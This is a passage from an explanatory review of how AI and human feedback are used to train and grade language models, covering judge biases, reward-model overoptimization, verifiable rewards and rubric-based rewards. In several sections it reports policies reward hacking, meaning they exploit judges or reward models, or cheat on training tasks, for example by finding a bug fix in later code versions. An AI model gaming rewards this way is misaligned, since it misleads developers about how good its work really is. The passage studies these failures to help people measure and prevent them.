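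The researchers tested each component in the first of eight rounds and measured the reward model's average score on several benchmarks. Filtering the data with judge models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the judge models human-labelled examples improved the score by 0.9 points over using judge models without them, so the human labels also helped with pairs that no person had seen.

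A second test varied what the raters had to work with:

| How people checked the pairs | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs | 71.0 |
| Raters saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Raters also saw model-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| Raters also used search engines, chatbots and other tools | 74.2 |

The first kind of rating, which is close to the classic RLHF task, gained only 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the batches of data the researchers used. Most of the benefit came from raters who looked up facts and had a model run the code. Raters had to make the decision themselves but could consult a chatbot, so the best "human" labels in this study relied partly on AI.

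The tests measured reward models, not the policies trained with them. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the judge models they used may have been too weak, so newer ones might do better without human examples.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took the opposite approach and banned language models from the rating work, but let raters search the internet. The dataset, from the chip company NVIDIA, has 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. The requirements were lower for general questions, which made up 46% of the total.

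Three to five people rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a short reason. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This removes much of the random error, but also informed dissent, such as when two experts notice a flaw that three other raters miss.

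The best reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. They beat the previous best reward models by about 10 points. Two months later, a Skywork model roughly a ninth of the size scored 92.8% and 80.0%. Its training set was hundreds of times larger and consisted mainly of pairs that only models had checked. HelpSteer3-Preference shows that careful human labels can train a strong reward model from little data. It doesn't show that human labels beat AI labels on the same pairs, because Wang and colleagues had no AI labels for comparison.

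### When a model grades the result

Apart from the 2023 experiments that people graded, much of this evidence relies on a model to grade the final policy. In Sharma, Keh and colleagues' study, GPT-4 or Claude supplied both the labels and the grades. That should have favoured the policies trained on its feedback, which makes their failure to beat simple imitation more convincing. Xu and colleagues used Claude to grade policies trained on GPT-4o's labels, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own preferences but still involves no human graders.

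Dubois and colleagues tested how far grades from AI models can be trusted. Across 11 kinds of model, simulated labels and graders produced almost the same ranking as human labels and graders, with a correlation of 0.98. But the simulated graders put ChatGPT well ahead of the best trained policy, by 61% to 47%, while people put the policy slightly ahead, by 55% to 53%. An AI grader can evidently tell good systems from bad ones and still misjudge a close comparison, and comparisons between human and AI labels are usually close.

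Using the same model to label training data and grade the results can also hide overtraining. When people did both jobs in the AlpacaFarm experiments, policies improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model. When a single GPT-4 judge did both, no decline appeared, which would have misled a developer about when to stop training.

The gap between human and model graders persists in newer work. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four judge models preferred the trained model to its starting model in 63.3% of comparisons and preferred the starting model in 13.3%. A majority of human graders preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the starting model in 8.7%. They called most of the remaining cases ties. Both groups favored the trained model overall, but people noticed the improvement less often. The human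 graders were few and had no special expertise.

Some studies of human feedback use a model in place of human raters. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, simulates raters with a reward model that is based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Where that model mispredicts people's preferences, its choices still count as correct in the results.

Human grades are an imperfect standard too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores for individual answers conflicted with direct rankings of the same answers in 60% of comparisons, for people and models alike. The choice between scores and rankings also strongly affected how well the trained models appeared to perform. The people who graded the 2023 comparisons mostly read short texts that need no special training to judge. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues recommended treating the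 judgments of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard, and their experiments did not test whether a model could replace those experts.

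## Where do AI judges go wrong?

An AI judge may label hundreds of thousands of pairs, so a policy has many chances to learn the judge's systematic errors. The best-measured errors depend on where an answer appears in the prompt, how long it is and which model wrote it. Judges released in 2026 still make some of these errors, but to very different degrees.

### Position

If a judge sees every pair of answers in both orders, each answer comes first once, so a judge with no position bias should pick the first answer half the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points from 50%, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points off. Among the 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 by 8.3. The researchers had switched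 off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, which might do better with it on.

Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal its bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge and also one of the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

The bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points off on MT-Bench. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries, the order of the summaries affected its verdict on 908 pairs. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second, and in one it chose whichever came first.

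AI judges are least reliable on close comparisons. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers reversed 7% of a three-judge panel's verdicts overall, but 28% of those with the narrowest margin, compared with 2% of those with the widest.

Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, cannot recover differences between responses that the judge didn't detect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested older open-weight judges in *Who Judges Matters* and found that 55% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. Random verdicts would reverse 50% of the time, so random error can't explain the result. After averaging, all of those pairs become ties. A developer needs a judge with little position bias on the developer's task, or most of the labels will carry no information.

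### Length

Evidence conflicts on whether an answer's length affects AI judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between extra length and the verdict, with a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a strong link between an answer's length and how highly newer models ranked it. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long tended to rank 1.3 places higher, after the researchers accounted for which model wrote it. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can be more complete, and completeness was one of the five criteria.

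Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some AI judges gave long answers high scores even when the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

Developers can reduce AI judges' bias toward longer answers by comparing answers of similar length, as Ettinger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's conversational data, or by adjusting win rates for length, as AlpacaEval 2 does. But both methods can also remove a longer answer's legitimate advantage.

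### Preference for the judge's own writing

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference was linked to how well they recognised their own text. Later experiments used questions with known answers to exclude cases where the judge's own answer was better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another problem with these measurements. A judge that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then pick its own wrong answer some of the time by chance. They therefore measured

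excess preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer to the same question)

This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries less often than other models'. But some of the preference was real. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

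Those judges are mostly from 2024 or earlier. For 2026 models, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Self-preference, in places |
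|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 could hardly have scored higher than 0.97, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second. Careless ranking might explain some of the Qwen results, since it would move answers near the bottom towards the middle, but it would have moved Claude Opus 5's answers down. Physicians had not finished checking the answers, so it remains unclear whose rankings better matched the answers' clinical quality.

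By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of what was judged. Its ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated selections that they and other models had made. A selection probably carries less of a model's style than a written answer does, which may be why the results differ.

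Familiar style would also explain why judges favour related models. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge evaluated its own answers, but judges from all four model families favoured related models, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. On average, a token from a related model was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from another family. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%.

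Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the written criteria also made little difference. The dependable correction is to use judges from model families that produced none of the answers.

### Preference for models trained on the judge's data

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these "students" against each other.

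The leakage score measures how far each student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average across both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the average is 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%. The score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the small model and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. It was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of teachers.

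The researchers then varied the connection between judge and student, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| How the judge was connected to the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the same company wrote them | 2.8% |
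| Judge only compared answers, for direct preference optimization | 5.2% |

The last row matters most for AI feedback. A student model that imitates the judge's answers picks up much more of the judge's preferences than one that learns only from the judge's choices. But many developers use both methods, and the score rose with the share of training answers that came from the judge, with no safe threshold.

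The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not work. On pairs with human labels, the researchers measured the gap between how often it wrongly chose a related student's answer and how often it wrongly rejected one. The gap was 17.8 points without correction and 18.3 with the instructions. Adjusting the scores with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3. A developer can avoid the overlap altogether by keeping the training judge and the evaluation judge separate, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) proposes.

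All the judges in Li's experiment predate 2026. Since newer judges still favour their own writing, they probably also favour students that imitate it, but that is an inference rather than a measurement.

### Training harder against a fixed judge

When a judge scores a fixed set of answers, its errors only make the results less accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that any systematic error becomes an incentive during training, because the policy changes its answers to earn more reward. This can lead to overoptimization, where the policy learns to exploit the judge and its scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

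Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model instead of people to label the preference data for training smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and treated the large model's score as true quality. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell.

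One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The gain in true quality followed this curve:

gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and measures how far optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10, beyond which the answers are worse than before training. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results, but the experiment used only simulated human preferences.

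Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall with real raters in the AlpacaFarm experiments. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that judges that reason before giving a verdict can also be susceptible.

A developer needs an independent measure, such as fresh human labels on answers from the current policy, to know when to stop training. A program can replace the judge for any part of an answer that it can check. Yu and colleagues found that this reduced how many failed answers received credit.

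### Why a panel is less independent than it looks

A panel of judges seems like an obvious remedy, but a majority vote removes only the errors that its members don't share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much a panel is worth with a standard formula:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.18. Adding judges hardly helps, since a hundred with the same correlation would raise the result to only about 2.5.

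Nine judges classified how two statements relate. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these cases, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction". Some of the human labels may themselves be mistaken, so the true figure may be somewhat lower. A developer could not identify these errors from the votes alone, because the judges agreed.

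Developers draw most of their judges from a few model families. Models in one family often share a design and much of their pretraining data, and many models have also learned from other companies' models, so they plausibly miss the same things. Choosing judges from different families does not reliably solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated within families than across them on one dataset, but less strongly on another. Some blind spots apparently come from features nearly all models share, or from the difficulty of the items.

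A panel of judges from different model families still helps against self-preference, because no single family's style dominates. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's composition changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding test questions doesn't remove this error, because the disagreement comes from the judges rather than the questions.

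### Correcting a judge with a gold set

Correcting known biases one at a time leaves the unknown ones in place, and the known corrections don't suit every judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested several configurations on three judge models and found no set of corrections they could recommend for all three.

A gold set, a small sample with carefully made human labels, lets a developer measure the judge's total bias without knowing its cause. The judge scores a large set of answers, and people label a random sample of them. Then:

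estimated score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's label) on the gold set

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of a new model's 10,000 answers. On a gold set of 500 expert-graded answers, it accepts 82% while the experts accept 74%. Because the judge accepts 8 points more than the experts, we estimate that experts would accept 80 − 8 = 72% of the new model's answers.

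The correction to an AI judge's scores has to be measured separately for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that uncorrected judge scores failed in every comparison it made, and that reusing one model's correction for another could introduce new errors. When the judge was very poor, even a separate correction for each model sometimes failed.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows why a judge with a high agreement rate can still rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. If the models are scored against the judge's answers, each is marked wrong wherever it improves on the judge, so A scores 95 and B, the better model, scores 85. In a real example,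 Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of a knowledge test's questions but got the ranking of the ten best models badly wrong.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

A gold set removes the bias, but the developer still has to pay for its labels. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels the judge can save, under these assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's verdict.
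- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The method has to give an unbiased estimate of the model's score.
- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

The best possible saving depends on ρ, which here is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Adding unlimited free verdicts is worth multiplying the number of human labels by at most

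1 / (1 − ρ²)

Under the last assumption, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the multiplier cannot exceed 2. A developer that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge also grades 900 correctly. In a favourable case, the judge catches all 100 of the model's errors but also rejects 100 correct answers. Half of its 200 rejections are false alarms, and only people can tell which half. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the multiplier is 1.8. As the model improves, its errors become rarer, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the model can't separate those errors from its own.

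A better judge raises the limit. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the maximum multiplier rises from 2 to 10. This can happen when a strong model judges a weak one, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In tests on a knowledge benchmark and MT-Bench, the multiplier was often well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit for models as good as the judge.

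The theorem is about measuring a model, not training one. It doesn't rule out larger savings when people label only the pairs where an AI judge has low confidence, as in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, because those pairs aren't a random sample. But the developer still needs an unbiased measurement to know whether the training worked.

For a model that is right about 90% of the time, measuring its score to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 860 human labels on randomly chosen answers. Adding an AI judge that is no better than the model can reduce that to 430 at best. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples both numbers. These numbers are small compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons used for training, but the developer needs a new set of labels for each model and each kind of task.

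The gold labels also have to be very accurate, because the correction treats them as the truth. If the people who make them accept the same persuasive wrong answers as the judge, the correction won't remove that bias. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to any cheap substitute for the true labels, including labels from poorly instructed crowd workers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model it is judging, any number of crowd labels can at best halve the number of expert labels a developer needs.

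## What is left for raters when answers are checked by a program or a rubric?

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need a judge model. The program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a set of tests on a piece of code. Either check gives a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Raters don't have to compare answers, but someone still has to supply the problem and the solution or tests.

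A program can't check most writing and advice. Developers can instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a judge model decide which criteria an answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, traces rubrics to education.

### What DeepSeek-R1's rewards covered

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that learned to reason mainly from verifiable rewards. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It earned rewards for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but not for the quality of the reasoning itself.

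The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write 16 answers to each question and compares them with each other:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

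DeepSeek-R1, the second model, added tasks that a program couldn't check:

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a known answer |
| Programming | 17,000 contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes | Tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Match with a known answer |
| Helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model |
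| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model |

The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether a proof was correct. They also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs.

The researchers trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference comparisons made by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of by raters. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers dropped the close pairs. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because more training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

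People had a small part in making DeepSeek-R1's reasoning readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. Human annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a model imitated their examples, and people checked the results.

### Writing problems, tests and simulated workplaces

Wen and colleagues trained a model on only the two simplest tests for each problem and showed that weak tests reward wrong programs. For about 7,700 contest problems, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept tests that exposed wrong solutions. This filter depended on solutions that contestants had already submitted.

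Tasks with several steps also need a training environment, which consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking or running code, and the simulated software that responds to them. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Airbnb in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program or a financial data terminal.

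Copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees cited a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000.

A task's author has to get the difficulty right. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to compare. The probability of this is

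p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With a 3% success rate, 16 attempts all fail 61% of the time, while 64 attempts all fail only 14% of the time. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a second person may have to solve it without seeing the solution.

The task's author also has to look for ways a model could cheat. A model that is supposed to fix a bug may find the fix in later versions of the code, for example. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to guard against reward hacking. Interviewees said that writing good tasks depends more on knowledge of the field and skill at prompting than on expertise in machine learning. They found managing contractors harder than recruiting them, partly because contractors might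 have a chatbot do the work.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied GRPO to medical and scientific questions that a program can't easily grade. For each question, a model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. A judge model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion:

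reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. A simplified rubric might have three criteria:

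- recommends about 150 mEq (weight 5);
- explains why the first dose is only a partial correction (weight 3);
- interprets the patient's test results (weight 2).

An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A program that checked only the dose would give 1 both to this answer and to one that also explained the risk.

The researchers used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and o3-mini wrote the science ones. The policy, Qwen2.5 7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

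Other policies learned from a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Compared with these, the best rubric-trained policies scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best results came from giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, rather than from the formula above. But the formula lets a developer see which criterion an answer failed. A fixed list of general criteria for all questions, such as being concise and correct, worked less well.

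Part of the improvement came from the reference answers rather than the rubrics. In another experiment, the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
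| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The reference answer and the rubric each added about 8 points on its own, and together they added 12. So a model that writes rubrics from reference answers saves the expert from listing criteria, but someone still has to supply good answers.

### Rubrics written by experts

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Such datasets can require hundreds of physicians, according to *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). Each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or "appropriate escalation" (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Criteria are worth between −10 and +10 points (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026), so a harmful statement can cancel points for useful ones. An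 answer that earns 15 of 20 possible points but also meets a criterion worth −5 scores (15 − 5) / 20 = 0.5.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. About 30% of the criteria it used described content to avoid. Clinicians may add the most by identifying such pitfalls. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored the same. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise.

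Physicians write the criteria, but a model usually applies them. On 3,000 examples graded by physicians, GPT-4.1's agreement with the physicians was 0.707, where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.681. Some of the physicians' disagreement could be random error, and some could be lasting differences of opinion about particular cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* could not separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. In its main analysis, differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation in verdicts unexplained.

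When the tasks are all similar, experts can write one rubric for all of them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric made at the investment company Vanguard for a model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the final score is the weighted average divided by 2. For example, scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 give 0.75.

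The researchers combined this score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. A policy trained only on the automatic measure found the answer in the top three results 71.9% of the time, no better than searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The test used general search questions rather than financial ones and had no model-written rubric for comparison, so it shows that a small amount of expert judgment can improve results but not that an expert was necessary.

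### Can a model write the rubric instead?

Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a model can write the rubrics, at least with a good reference answer. Direct comparisons with human-written rubrics are less encouraging. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for generating rubrics recovered only 53.8% of what the human-written ones contained, and it started from general criteria chosen by people. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics shared little wording with human ones, although a judge model found a moderate overlap in meaning.

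A rubric that omits one criterion can reverse the verdict. One request in *RubricBench* was infeasible as stated, and the human-written rubric required an answer to acknowledge this. The model-written rubric instead checked for particular programming libraries, so it accepted a misleading answer that seemed complete and rejected an honest one with working code.

A model may also miss an error in the question. One chemistry question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model-written rubric labels an explanation of how immulcifiers work as important.

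Tkachenko and colleagues tried to improve model-written rubrics without asking people for labels. Their method, Rubricon, tests each criterion on answers from a strong model and a weak one:

edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

If 80% of the strong model's answers and 30% of the weak model's meet a criterion, its edge is 0.5. Rubricon drops a criterion if its edge is below −0.1 or if an evasive answer could satisfy it. It also generates deliberately bad answers and adds criteria for flaws that the rubric misses.

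The researchers then ranked eight other models' answers to each task, once with Rubricon's rubric and once with an expert's. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.43 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) and ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 across four benchmarks. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't produce identical rankings either, and some answers may be close in quality, so 0.43 doesn't mean that more than half the criteria were wrong.

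Even an imperfect rubric can train a useful policy. Training on Rubricon's rubrics raised a small Qwen model's score on the physicians' HealthBench criteria by 20.5% relative to its starting score. A weak policy has many obvious faults, so an ordinary list of criteria is probably enough to improve it. Criteria that only an expert would think of should matter more once those faults are gone.

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and edit generated rubrics, which takes much less time than writing them from scratch. They work for Handshake AI, which sells expert-made data and so has an interest in this advice, but the advice is consistent with the gaps that *RubricBench* found.

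### The cost of a rubric per answer

An expert writes a rubric once, and a judge can then apply it to every answer to that prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing a rubric takes three hours at $100 an hour. The policy generates 16 answers to the prompt in each of eight passes through the data, and the developer uses the rubric in ten training runs. That makes 16 × 8 × 10 = 1,280 answers, so the $300 rubric costs about $0.23 per score, not counting the cost of running the judge. With only one training run, it would cost $2.34 per score.

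The developer still has to pay for rubrics in advance. At this rate, rubrics for 10,000 prompts would cost $3 million, which is a strong reason to have a model write the first draft or to use one rubric for many prompts. Bansal and colleagues derived a rubric from 100 graded queries and used it to score roughly 630,000 rewritten queries in one pass through the training data.

Using a model to score answers against a rubric can be very cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to train a small Qwen model on prompts with complicated instructions, each with an expert-curated rubric of about seven criteria. Over 50 training steps, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 12,800 answers for roughly $12, or about a tenth of a cent per answer.

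The training run was less impressive. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two passes. This isn't the usual pattern of overoptimization, because the judge's scores fell. On 81 held-out prompts, the best of ten saved versions scored 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. The researchers chose that version using the same 81 prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

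They then had both models write new answers and used GPT-5.4 mini as a second judge. The difference was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.243). The check was inconclusive, and because both the answers and the judge had changed, it can't show whether the policy had learned to suit the first judge's scoring.

### High scores for bad answers

A policy can earn undeserved points if the judge applies the rubric badly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share, by weight, that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

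With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

Both judges accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied claims as stated, and gave credit for the right topic when the criterion required a precise claim. Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors by putting only one requirement in each criterion. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric instead covers the patient's weight and three test results.

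Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, both to train the policies and to grade their HealthBench answers. Some of the improvement on HealthBench may therefore come from the policies learning what GPT-4o mini scores highly, rather than from better answers. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because its questions have known answers.

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria that the rubric lacks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without a rubric were also models, so this doesn't prove that people would agree. But the result makes sense, because a policy can meet many criteria of the form "mentions X" by mentioning more things,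 and each extra claim can be wrong.

A rubric can't list every false statement an answer might contain. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether medical rubrics could distinguish original answers from versions with invented information. Adding criteria helped at first, but the improvement levelled off on HealthBench. Tkachenko and colleagues noticed that HealthBench's human-written example answers don't score highly on its own criteria. One possible reason is that the criteria reward more detail than a physician would normally give.

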